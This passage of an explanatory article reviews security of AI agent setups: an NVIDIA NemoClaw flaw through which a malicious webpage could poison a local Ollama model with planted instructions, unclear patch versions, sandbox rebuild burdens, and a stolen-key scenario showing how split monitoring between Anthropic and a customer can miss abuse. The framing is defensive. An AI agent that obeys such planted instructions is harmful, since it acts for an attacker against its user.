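Nvidia announced a patch on 25 August, but it was unclear which version contained it. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), Nvidia's bulletin listed version 0.0.25 as both affected and repaired. In The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), Luz named version 0.0.35 as the fix for Mac and Linux, so users of those systems can avoid the ambiguity by installing 0.0.35 or later. The Hacker News knew of no attacks using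 the flaw.

Windows users had no fix at that point, only a warning that Nvidia had added to one way of installing Ollama on Windows. The bulletin described the affected product as NemoClaw for Linux, so a Windows user who read it could easily have concluded that she was safe.

Judging by its documentation, Nvidia has since closed the gap for new installations. *Choose an Inference Provider* now allows this Windows arrangement only if Ollama accepts connections solely from its own computer and rejects requests addressed to unfamiliar names, the protections that were missing in August.

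It is less clear whether older Windows installations are protected. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for versions 0.0.121 to 0.0.140 list changes to how NemoClaw sets up Ollama on Windows, but no fix for this flaw. Someone who installed NemoClaw in the summer should therefore check that her model server isn't open to the network, rather than assume an update changed the old setting. An update also might not remove instructions that an attacker had already planted, so if she suspects an attack, she should replace the model too.

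### A protective layer needs patches too

Before the August flaw, the UAE Cyber Security Council had already told NemoClaw users to install version 0.0.18 or later because of flaws that could expose information. In August, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) listed multiple versions of both NemoClaw and the OpenShell sandbox as vulnerable. Such flaws are not unusual in new software, and Nvidia still calls NemoClaw an early preview.

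NemoClaw also makes it slower to patch OpenClaw. When OpenClaw's maintainers fix a flaw, Nvidia has to include the new version in NemoClaw, and the user has to update NemoClaw and then rebuild her existing sandbox, which otherwise keeps the old software. A user who stops after the update may believe she has the fix when her agent is still running without it. Some older sandboxes that use local models can't be rebuilt, according to Nvidia's *Choose a Local Inference Server*, so their owners have to back them up and create new ones.

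NemoClaw is probably still an improvement for most people who would otherwise run OpenClaw with no sandbox. A hijacked agent on an unprotected laptop can open every document on it. The August flaw affected only people with a particular setup, and an attacker had to be on the same network or get the user to visit a malicious page. But the improvement depends on the user installing updates for two products instead of one, and NemoClaw had reached version 0.0.140 less than nine months after its release.

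### Does anyone watch the boundary?

The four mixtures leave different work to the user.

| Arrangement | Who patches the agent software | Where commands run | What the user must still look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents with the customer's sandbox | Anthropic patches the harness; customer patches the image and worker | Customer's machines or a sandbox company's | Network limits, keys, isolation and logs |
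| Personal Computer | Perplexity supplies the software | A spare machine, with full access to it | What is on the machine, and every approval |
| NemoClaw | User installs updates from Nvidia and rebuilds sandboxes | A sandbox on the user's machine | The sandbox, and any local model server |
| Hosted OpenClaw, one gateway each | Hosting company | The customer's own gateway | Accounts, skills and permissions |

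Supporters of the split version of Managed Agents can argue that an attacker must get past two sets of defenders. Anthropic sees the tool calls and their results, while the customer's security staff see the programs running in the sandbox and the connections they make. A malicious program in the sandbox image might return normal results to Anthropic while sending files to a stranger, and the customer's network monitoring could catch it. A customer of an ordinary hosted service can't monitor the provider's network this way.

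But each party sees only part of what happens. Suppose a thief copies the worker's key and uses it from another computer to claim some of the company's jobs. Anthropic sees a valid key at an unfamiliar address, which could just mean the company has moved its worker to a new machine. The company's network shows nothing suspicious, because the thief isn't using it. The jobs still get done, though the results may be false. Anthropic has the better evidence of the theft, even though it has told the company that noticing a stolen key is the company's responsibility.

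The company could detect this by comparing Anthropic's session history with its own worker's log, ideally using a program that runs every few minutes. If the history contains a tool result that the worker never produced, someone else has the key. Neither record would reveal this alone, and the company has to make the comparison itself.

Dividing the work can combine the strengths of hosting and self-hosting, but only if the customer does its own share well and checks where its work meets the provider's. Written duties help because the customer can see what its share is. NemoClaw's users had no comparable list when the model server was left open. Nvidia's software opened the server, Ollama's software dropped its check, and the user saw a message suggesting that everything was local.
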